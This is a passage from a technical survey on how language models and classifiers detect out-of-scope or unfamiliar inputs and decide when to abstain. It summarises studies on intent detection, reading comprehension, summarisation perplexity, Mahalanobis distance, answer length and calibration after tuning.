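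Crowd workers wrote both the in-scope and out-of-scope requests, so the two are similar in style. Some out-of-scope requests were failed attempts to write for one of the 150 intents, and the rest were responses to prompts about topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. For example, the assistant has an intent for "how high are the rewards on my discover card" but none for "what's the extended zipcode for my address".

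BERT, a 2018 language model fine-tuned on the intents, was the most accurate classifier on in-scope requests. When it rejected requests whose maximum softmax probability (MSP) fell below a threshold, it assigned 96.2% of in-scope test requests to the right intent but rejected only 52.3% of out-of-scope ones. With a 151st class for out-of-scope requests, it caught 40.3% of them when that class had 100 training examples and 59.2% when it had 250.

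The 52.3% was measured at a single threshold, which may not have suited this purpose. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best overall score on validation data that held 3,000 in-scope requests and only 100 out-of-scope ones, so missing an out-of-scope request barely lowered the score. A higher threshold would have rejected more requests of both kinds.

### Unsupported requests on a supported subject

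In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked how close 100 of these out-of-scope requests were to the supported ones. They found four about banking and none about credit cards. Most of the requests should therefore be fairly easy for a banking-only assistant to reject, but many are probably much closer to what an assistant covering all ten domains supports.

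To build a harder test, they took CLINC150's 15 banking intents, removed five that resembled the others, and trained classifiers on the remaining ten. A classifier might learn "bill balance" (how much a bill is) but not "bill due" (when to pay it). Requests for the removed intents are therefore in the system's domain but out of its scope. They did the same with the credit card intents, and also removed 27 of the 77 intents in BANKING77, a more detailed banking dataset. For each test, they chose the threshold that maximized the sum of in-scope accuracy and the share of out-of-scope requests rejected.

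The table shows results for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, trained on ten examples per intent. RoBERTa was generally the best of the five models. In-scope accuracy counts a wrongly rejected request as an error.

| Assistant | Requests to reject | Share rejected | In-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (10 intents) | Other subjects | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| Banking (10 intents) | Removed banking intents | 86.4% | 76.6% |
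| Credit cards (10 intents) | Other subjects | 94.6% | 87.5% |
| Credit cards (10 intents) | Removed card intents | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| BANKING77 (50 intents) | Other subjects | 94.0% | 70.3% |
| BANKING77 (50 intents) | Removed banking intents | 79.1% | 59.7% |

Requests from the same domain were harder to reject, and the assistant also wrongly rejected more of the requests it could have handled. Judging by its precision figures, the first assistant wrongly rejected about 114 of 500 in-scope requests when the test used removed banking intents, and about 46 when it used other subjects. Results varied by several points between training runs, but with ten examples per intent, all five models rejected a smaller share of requests with removed intents than of requests on other subjects in all three datasets.

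Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tested whether shared keywords explain why a classifier confuses intents, since requests about when a bill is due and how much it is both contain "bill". For each of the most confused pairs of intents, they masked the five words the two most often had in common, then ran the classifier again. Most of the confusion remained. One request evidently read "I need to know what day I need to pay my water bill". With "need", "know", "pay" and "bill" masked, RoBERTa still labeled it "bill balance" with 84% confidence. Another request was about improving a credit score. With "credit" and "score" masked, RoBERTa labeled it a request to change a credit limit, with 86% confidence.

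Keyword overlap is not the whole cause, though the test does not rule out subtler cues. For example, the masking left in the word "water", which people also use when asking about the balance of a water bill. The second example looks more like the fox from the previous section, because something in the remaining words fit a wrong label well. RoBERTa was also more confident on the removed intents when trained on the full in-scope training set than when trained on five examples per intent.

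### Unfamiliar sentences with familiar labels

Li and colleagues extended their criticism of image detectors to text by testing a classifier on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used BART, a language model fine-tuned on a varied collection of sentence pairs called Multi-NLI, on which it was 96.3% accurate. For unfamiliar inputs they used SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

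On SNLI, the FPR@95 was between 0.950 and 0.957 for the MSP and three related scores, no better than the 0.95 expected from guessing. On QNLI, the paper's main text reports values above 0.92, but its appendix lists values from 0.826 to 0.884. Even at the lower rates, most of the unfamiliar pairs went undetected.

The SNLI result is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. The change from Multi-NLI to SNLI is a covariate shift, because both use the same three labels and every SNLI pair has a correct answer that BART can give. If the first caption says that a man is playing a guitar on stage and the second says that he is asleep, "contradiction" is right, and a useful system should say so with confidence. FPR@95 doesn't measure how often BART mislabeled the captions, which is what matters for abstention. QNLI is closer to a semantic shift, because its task is to decide whether a sentence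 answers a question, and the label "contradiction" doesn't really fit that task.

### Reading-comprehension questions from other sources

Kamath and colleagues measured errors directly, using a version of BERT trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a span of the passage. They tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, built from sources such as news articles, trivia questions and snippets of web pages. Every question in these mixtures had an answer in its passage, so the study is about mistakes on unfamiliar material, not unanswerable questions.

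The model's answers matched the reference answer on 81% of SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of questions in the other datasets. Its confidence score was MaxProb, the probability of the most likely span, which is the MSP with spans in place of classes. MaxProb was lower on average for the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. When it was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere, but with a single threshold it would answer in both cases or abstain in both.

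To correct this, they trained a second classifier, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether the model's answer was right. It was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest span probabilities. Half of its training data came from SQuAD and half from another dataset, which was never the one used in the test. The table gives the average share of questions each system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%.

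| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, after also training the model on 2,000 questions from another dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row is calculated from the model's accuracy, which averages about 60% over the mixtures. A perfect confidence score would rank all the right answers above the wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, the system could then give every right answer and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total, for a coverage of 60% ÷ 0.8 = 75%. The calibrator closed about 30% of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect score at 80% accuracy, and less than a fifth of it at 90%.

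The calibrator can change the order of the answers as well as recalibrate confidence. Passage length was an important input, and removing it lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, but Kamath and colleagues also note that typical lengths differ greatly between datasets. The calibrator may therefore have learned partly to recognize which kind of dataset a question came from, which would help less if unfamiliar questions came with passages of ordinary length.

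The gains also depended on which extra data was used. Two datasets that both use web snippets helped each other most, and none helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When all the test questions came from a single source, MaxProb ranked answers almost as well as the calibrator did. It fell behind when it had to compare answers from different sources.

A method that uses more compute did slightly better without extra training data. It runs the model 30 times with different parts of the network randomly switched off and averages the probability of the chosen answer. This raised coverage at 80% accuracy to 57.5%, or to 60.0% when combined with the calibrator.

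Some of the apparent overconfidence came from strict grading. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident errors from a calibrator trained partly on news questions and tested on trivia. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly different span from the reference. The same was true of 34 out of 100 confident errors on HotpotQA.

They also ran a smaller experiment with SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer but that closely resemble ordinary ones. Calling a question unanswerable whenever MaxProb fell below the best available threshold scored 53.1%, and using the calibrator scored 54.0%. Calling every question unanswerable would have scored 48.9%. Training the model on SQuAD 2.0 also did not make its confidence better at predicting mistakes on the original mixtures. For these models, predicting errors on unfamiliar but answerable questions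 and recognizing unanswerable questions were largely separate skills.

### Larger models and near requests

BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than current language models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* repeated the comparison of near and far inputs in 2023 with LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Besides the MSP over the class names, it tested scores based on an input's embedding, the list of numbers the model computes at the input's last token. One of these, the cosine score, measures how close the embedding's direction is to the directions of familiar examples' embeddings.

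In the far test, the familiar texts were internet newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones came from other datasets, such as film reviews. In the near test, half of CLINC150's banking intents were familiar and the other half were unfamiliar. The table shows AUROCs.

| Model | Far, cosine | Far, MSP | Near, cosine | Near, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, not fine-tuned | 0.998 | 0.441 | 0.891 | 0.720 |
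| LLaMA-65B, not fine-tuned | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.956 | 0.823 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the familiar classes | 0.993 | 0.959 | 0.964 | 0.936 |

Before fine-tuning, embedding-based scores gave near-perfect results on far texts, while the maximum softmax probability (MSP) performed close to chance because a model that has not been trained on the task often fails to produce the class names. On near requests, the smallest model, using its cosine score, initially accepted 59% of the unfamiliar ones at the usual 95% threshold, and fine-tuning cut this to 15%.

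Fine-tuning also helped the MSP. This is compatible with the RoBERTa result, where more training raised confidence on the removed intents, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, and confidence on familiar requests can rise further than confidence on near ones. Model quality clearly mattered too. On the same near test, the MSP of a fine-tuned RoBERTa had an AUROC of only 0.670, and RoBERTa tended to label "what are my bills this month" as a question about a bank balance. LLaMA usually got such requests right but still made errors on "what is the balance on my bills".

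Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, put into practice the density ratio from the previous section. They divide the probability that the original model gives a text, $p_{\text{base}}(x)$, by the probability from a version fine-tuned on familiar texts, $p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

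A high ratio suggests that a text is unfamiliar; the original model represents human writing in general. With Llama 2, the ratio distinguished newsgroup posts from film reviews almost perfectly. On CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests, its AUROC was 0.917. An older method by Podolskiy and colleagues, based on Mahalanobis distance, reached 0.982 on the same data because, unlike the ratio, it was trained with the intent labels. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues think the large number of intents explains the older method's advantage, which fits the earlier point that a classifier with more classes has to learn more features.

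More recent results follow the same pattern. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into a small number of active features, to record which features usually follow which from layer to layer on familiar text. They treated text that produced unusual sequences as unfamiliar. With two Gemma 2 models, this method's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99 on far texts but 0.74 and 0.84 on CLINC150. The ratio method, which they ran for comparison, scored above 0.99 on far texts and about 0.85 to 0.87 on CLINC150.

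Some errors on inputs close to the training distribution come from the labels. When Shaheen and Mendelson treated business news as familiar and technology news as unfamiliar, the technology stories their method accepted most readily were mostly about company finances, including one headed "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales". An editor could have filed that story under business, so accepting it can hardly be counted as an error.

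### Off-topic requests to today's assistants

Developers of current assistants often skip the classifier and the threshold. They describe the assistant's scope in its instructions and rely on the model to decline anything else, which is verbal abstention. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) does this for intent detection by listing the intents and an out-of-scope label in the prompt and having the model pick one.

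An assistant that answers from a collection of documents needs to check both whether a question is on topic and whether the documents can answer it. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes such an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. A language model decides whether a message is on topic before the system searches its documents. An on-topic question that the documents don't cover would pass this check, so the instructions also tell the answering model to admit when the retrieved passages are insufficient and direct the user to the support team.

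In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to such instructions. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and gave each one on-topic questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. The exam questions should be easy to recognize as off-topic. The table shows some of the English results, all for models from 2025 or earlier.

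| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |

A model with a low refusal rate here may still have noticed the change of subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku can surely tell an exam question from a banking request, and probably answered because it could. A classifier with ten banking intents can't answer the exam question. When Lei and colleagues reworded the off-topic questions to look on-topic, refusals fell sharply for most models, including GPT-5, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes a test closer to the near-distribution case, where simulated coworkers ask an AI agent questions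 related to its task that it lacks the information to answer.

Adding a reminder of the instructions after each question helped some assistants a great deal. With it, Llama 3.3 refused 98.4% of the plain off-topic questions and still accepted 98.3% of the on-topic ones. Gemma 3 (27B) already refused 94.2% of the off-topic questions without the reminder. Adding it raised this to 97.4% but lowered the share of on-topic questions Gemma accepted from 73.7% to 37.1%.

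## What does the probability of a generated answer measure?

If an assistant relies only on its instructions to decline questions, its developer has no threshold to adjust. A developer who can read the model's token probabilities can turn them into a score for each answer and set a threshold on that score. These probabilities aren't always available. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could test a token-probability threshold on Llama 3 8B but not on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because they had no access to those models' probabilities.

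The most direct score is the sequence likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a question *x*, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Since almost every factor is below one, the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. The mean log-probability averages over the tokens instead:

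$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The exponential of the mean token log-probability $\ell$, written $e^{\ell}$, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) calls the length-normalised token probability. Perplexity is the reciprocal, $e^{-\ell}$, so low perplexity means high confidence. All three scores rank answers from most to least confident in the same order.

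Two other scores use only part of the answer's probabilities. The minimum token probability is the lowest probability of any token in the answer. First-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary *V* before it writes anything:

$$H_1 = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x) \log p(v \mid x)$$

The table compares a short answer with a long one.

| Score | Three tokens at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 | Twenty tokens at 0.95 |
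|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.846 | 0.358 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.056 | −0.051 |
| Geometric mean per token | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| Perplexity | 1.057 | 1.053 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Sequence likelihood ranks the short answer far above the long one, while every other score in the table ranks the short answer slightly lower. The table omits first-token entropy because it depends on the probabilities of tokens the model didn't choose. If the short answer's first token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has the remaining 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If ten other tokens share the 0.1 equally, the entropy is 0.56.

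### Several wordings of one answer

All of these scores apply to a particular string of words, but a user cares about its meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might name the capital of France by writing "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If each has a probability of 0.3, the meaning has a probability of 0.9, but no single answer scores above 0.3. Suppose the model also gives one wrong answer to another question a probability of 0.5. A system that abstains when the score is below 0.4 would then withhold Paris and show the wrong answer.

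The probability of a meaning *m* is the sum over all the strings that express it:

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ means } m} p(y \mid x)$$

There are too many such strings to list, so researchers usually estimate the sum by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning, as in semantic entropy, which a later section covers.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice questions, where "PC" can take probability away from the listed answer "computer". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this can't change which choice wins if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two choices. For example, if the only two choices have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, the other strings share 0.15, which is less than the gap of 0.35.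 But those strings can still affect whether the model abstains. If the whole 0.15 belongs to synonyms of the top choice, its meaning has a probability of 0.75, but a model that abstains below 0.70 would still withhold it because the listed wording has only 0.60.

### Form and content

The probability of an answer also combines two things that matter differently for abstention: whether the model replies in the expected form, and what it writes if it does. Let *F* be the set of replies in the expected form, such as a bare year for a question that begins with "when". By the chain rule of probability, any reply *y* in that set has the probability

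$$p(y \mid x) = P(F \mid x) \times p(y \mid x, F)$$

The table applies this to four questions, using invented figures. The second and fourth scores are the same as in the ten-question example from the first section.

| Question | Probability of replying with a bare year | Probability of this year, given a bare year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Page and Brin start Google? | 0.95 | 0.80 (1998) | 0.76 |
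| When did Zuckerberg start Google? | 0.60 | 0.80 (1998) | 0.48 |
| When did Zuckerberg start Google? Reply with a year only. | 0.99 | 0.80 (1998) | 0.79 |
| What is the founding year of the University of Tartu? | 0.95 | 0.44 (1802) | 0.42 |

Zuckerberg didn't start Google, so no year is correct. The content probability of 1998 is still high because it is by far the year most strongly linked to the founding of Google. Like a classifier's softmax, this probability only measures how likely an answer is relative to the other answers, so it can be high even when all of them are wrong.

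Any evidence of the false premise is therefore in the form probability. In the second row, other replies, including corrections such as "He didn't", have a total probability of 0.40. The instruction in the third row removes most of this probability, and the false-premise question then scores higher than the genuine one in the first row. Example questions in the prompt, each followed by a short answer, could have the same effect. For Tartu, the model nearly always gives a year, but the score is low because the probability is spread over several years. A threshold of 0.50 withholds the answers in the second and fourth rows without distinguishing between them.

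A low form probability doesn't prove that a question has a false premise either. A model that tends to answer in full sentences may write "Google was founded in 1998" in reply to the genuine question, which also lowers the probability of the bare year. The form probability is informative only when compared with the same model's form probability on similar ordinary questions.

Scores that use only part of the answer differ in how they separate form from content. In a model that writes years digit by digit, almost every plausible founding year begins with 1, so first-token entropy can be close to zero even if the model splits its probability between 1632 and 1802. The minimum token probability would reveal that split at the second digit. Neither score would necessarily reveal the problem with Zuckerberg, because every digit of 1998 may be probable.

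### Perplexity on unfamiliar documents

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues ran an early test of whether perplexity can detect unfamiliar inputs. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on BBC articles with short summaries, then had it summarize documents from other sources. Two sets of news articles were near the training data, one from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other, Newsroom, from 38 publishers. Three sets were far from it, one of Reddit stories and two of conversations. The table gives the AUROC for telling each set from BBC articles using the perplexity of the model's summaries.

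| Documents | Distance from BBC news | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Near | 0.424 |
| Newsroom | Near | 0.665 |
| Forum discussions | Far | 0.800 |
| Chat dialogues | Far | 0.851 |
| Reddit stories | Far | 0.909 |

The AUROC for CNN/DailyMail is below 0.5, so the model was usually more confident in its summaries of those articles than of BBC articles. The model summarized some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Averaging the perplexity over ten runs, with parts of the network randomly switched off in each, raised the AUROC only to 0.497 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.774 on Newsroom.

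This looks like the failure of image classifiers on near inputs, but the consequences were milder because the change of publisher, which perplexity missed, did little harm to the summaries. Human raters gave summaries of BBC articles about 3.5 out of 5 and summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles about 3.1, compared with 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. Every article can have a good summary, so the change of publisher is closer to a covariate shift than to a semantic one.

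Perplexity was also worse at ranking summaries by quality when the documents were unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The agreement between low perplexity and high human ratings was 0.256 on BBC articles, 0.186 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.081 on Reddit stories and 0.068 on chat dialogues. Each figure is rough because each set had only 100 rated summaries.

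### Relative Mahalanobis distance

To replace perplexity, Ren and colleagues measured how far a document or summary lay from the training data inside the network. They averaged the model's final hidden states over all the tokens to get one vector *z* per text. They then fitted a normal distribution with mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* to the vectors of the training texts. The Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form, is

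$$\text{MD}(z; \mu, \Sigma) = (z - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Some texts are unusual in ways that have nothing to do with their source, such as their length. To cancel these out, they fitted a second distribution to a broad sample of web pages and subtracted the distance to it:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z; \mu_{\text{train}}, \Sigma_{\text{train}}) - \text{MD}(z; \mu_{\text{web}}, \Sigma_{\text{web}})$$

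Suppose an oddly long BBC article has a distance of 30 from the training data and 32 from the web pages, while a CNN article has distances of 25 and 20. The plain distance makes the BBC article look less familiar. The relative distance is −2 for the BBC article and +5 for the CNN article, which correctly ranks the BBC article as more familiar. Apart from constants, the relative distance is the logarithm of the density ratio from the earlier sections, with web pages used in place of the unfamiliar inputs that a developer can't collect in advance.

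On the summaries, the distance after subtraction had an AUROC of 0.958 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.962 for Newsroom, and above 0.99 for all three far sets. The plain distance was nearly as good, at 0.944 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.933 for Newsroom. The subtraction helped more on the source documents, where it raised the AUROC for CNN/DailyMail from 0.651 to 0.828.

Ren and colleagues repeated the test with an English–French translation model and nine other sets of sentences. Perplexity scored between 0.34 and 0.66, and below 0.5 on six of the nine. The relative distance, computed from the source sentences, scored between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight sets but only 0.389 on legal text. Almost half of the distinct words in the legal set also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any set, which may explain why the method rated legal text as familiar. The model also translated legal text better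 than any other text tested, including held-out sentences from its own training source. So although the method failed to detect legal text as OOD, a system would have been right to translate it.

The relative distance barely separated good summaries from bad ones within the BBC articles, where its τ with human ratings was 0.053. Its τ was 0.385 when all the rated sets were pooled, probably because the distance separated the sources with good summaries from those with bad ones. Adding its percentile rank to that of perplexity gave a τ of 0.415, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone.

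That weakness may explain why the method did badly in a later comparison that had a different goal. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on four tasks with three older chat models. The plain and relative distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer comes from the same model as a true one, so its hidden states need not look unusual.

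### Answer length

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length doesn't remove the effect of length on confidence. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines relating the length of Llama 3.1 8B's translations to several measures of uncertainty. For German to English, on a normalized scale, uncertainty from sequence likelihood rose with length (a slope of 0.445), while uncertainty from perplexity fell slightly (−0.076), as did average entropy per token (−0.113). Two of three measures of translation quality showed no significant trend with length, so longer translations should not have been rated as more or less uncertain because of their length.

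Averaging can favor longer answers, such as full sentences. Suppose a model writes "Mark Zuckerberg started Google in the year 1998", with a probability of 0.5 for the year and 0.98 for each of the seven words before it. The geometric mean is 0.90, but it would be 0.5 for the year alone. Most of those seven words come from the question, so repeating its false premise raises the mean. The sequence likelihood (0.43) and the minimum token probability (0.5) still reflect the uncertainty about the year.

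Vashurin and colleagues corrected the bias by subtracting from each answer's uncertainty the amount the fitted line predicts for its length. They measured the benefit with the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. On translation, with quality judged by the COMET metric, the correction raised the ratio by an average of 0.09 for sequence likelihood and 0.05 for perplexity.

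In other tasks, longer answers are wrong more often. This was true of Llama 3.1's solutions to school mathematics problems, so for such tasks the method adds back the part of the trend that reflects quality. This version raised the ratio by 0.09 for perplexity but did not raise it for sequence likelihood, perhaps because sequence likelihood's penalty on long solutions was already useful. Agnimo and colleagues found a stronger link between length and error in answers that Llama 2 13B based on supplied documents. The share of answers containing unsupported statements rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty scores.

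Answer length can also distort tests of confidence scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven ways of grading answers. One common grader, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer and tends to mark down correct answers that contain extra words. Sequence likelihood also gives these answers low confidence, so the AUROC rises because of length rather than correctness. Answer length alone was competitive with real confidence scores under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last under language-model graders, which agreed best with human judgments on 450 answers. Older AUROCs for sequence likelihood may therefore be too high if they depend on word overlap.

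### Typing errors, rewording and language

A system that abstains should not reject an answerable question because of how someone typed it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 confidence scores on trivia and mathematics questions with one or two random typing errors. Most scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as they did without the errors. Adding earlier chat to the prompt also did little harm. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation worsened the rankings more, particularly for probability-based scores on GPT-4o mini.

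These results concern ranking among questions that all have the same alteration. If typing errors lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on clean questions would withhold more correct answers. Bakman and colleagues tested thresholds separately by changing the questions used to choose them. They set each threshold to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. For Llama 3 8B's mean log-probability on one trivia dataset, the average miss was 3 percentage points when they chose the threshold on other questions from that dataset, 9 points with questions from Google searches, and 10 with mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini showed no such pattern, with average misses of 3.5 to 5.5 points. Language also matters, since the models Grimbly tested had to withhold most of their answers in African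 languages to keep the error rate they had in English.

Findings on rewording are mixed. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases mostly left its estimates stable, but reordering the same evidence did not. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) found larger effects on multiple-choice questions, where paraphrases could substantially change the model's confidence and enlarge the answer sets produced by conformal prediction. This method returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, so less useful confidence scores lead to larger sets.

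As a remedy, Xin and colleagues average over several paraphrases and replace the raw probabilities with a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states. This made the sets up to two to four times smaller, mostly because of the classifier; the averaging mainly made the results more stable. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), sampling answers across paraphrases improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

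A confidence score can be stable without being sensitive to whether the answer is right. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence scores on 11 models. Most scores changed little when the instructions or the wording of an answer changed, as they should, but most also changed too little when the answer's meaning changed. Standard tests can miss this problem, as a simulation in the paper shows. The simulation gave each question a random difficulty and used a score based only on that difficulty, not on the answer. The score's calibration was almost perfect and its AUROC was 0.83. A score can therefore do well on ordinary questions by separating easy ones from hard ones. Such a score might class a false-premise question about a famous company as easy.

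### How tuning changes the probabilities

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and produce replies people prefer. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but this later training hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made open models more overconfident in every language tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

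Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are well calibrated, even about the meanings of their answers. Suppose that when a model gives one meaning a probability of 70%, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every string with that meaning would improve the model's predictions of the training text. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, which meaning it will express. They argue that this reasoning doesn't cover training that rewards preferred answers, because such training doesn't penalize wrong probabilities in the same way.

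They tested this in more than 650 experiments, sampling 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or in a sentence. Many of the tuned models were not, and those were typically overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on people's preferences between answers.

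Some researchers also blame fine-tuning on examples. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning in a range of open models. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give each correct token slightly less than full probability, helped preserve calibration but helped much less in some settings. The Mistral comparison covers one family of models and adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

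Worse calibration does not necessarily make a confidence threshold less effective, as the first section explained, and perfect calibration would not solve the problem of false premises. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence, and five of them have a false premise. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions if 80 of its answers are right, even if it gets all five false-premise questions wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument applies to kinds of question that are reasonably common in the training data. Pretraining is much less likely to correct the probabilities for rare kinds.

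## Can answer confidence separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones?

On ordinary factual questions, the probabilities a model assigns to its answer help predict whether the answer is right, and the scores that need the least compute can be among the best. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared six confidence scores on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, with 1,000 questions for each of the six model-dataset combinations. Confidence at the first token, which can be computed from a single answer, predicted correctness best in five combinations and came within 0.002 of the best AUROC in the sixth. One of the other scores required sampling ten more answers per question.

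Models also seem to use something like this score when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took 1,000 hard factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and gave each one four answer options. GPT-4o first had to pick one of the four, and the researchers recorded the probability of its choice, calibrated on a separate 1,000 questions. It then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

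GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its first-round confidence helped predict which ones. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and at 77% confidence the model was as likely to abstain as to answer. The researchers also tried to predict abstention from each question's difficulty, wording and topic, and from how well it matched related text on Wikipedia. On a common scale, confidence had an effect of 0.99, about ten times as large as any of these.

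To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the average difference between its activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The way the researchers defined confidence weakens this evidence a little. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so the difference they added partly encodes the choice to abstain.

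Confidence can also drive abstention without making it accurate. GPT-4o's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, accepting only the most confident 43% of answers would give about 94% accuracy. When GPT-4o itself decided which questions to answer, it answered 43% and got 69% of those right, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. The comparison is rough because the model's preferred answer changed on 18% of the questions between rounds, but an external confidence threshold would probably have done much better. Gemma's confidence also influenced when it abstained, even though its AUROC was only 0.62.

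Despite the warning, every question in the study had a correct answer among its options. The study therefore shows that low confidence makes these models abstain, but it doesn't show whether their confidence is low when a question has no answer.

### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

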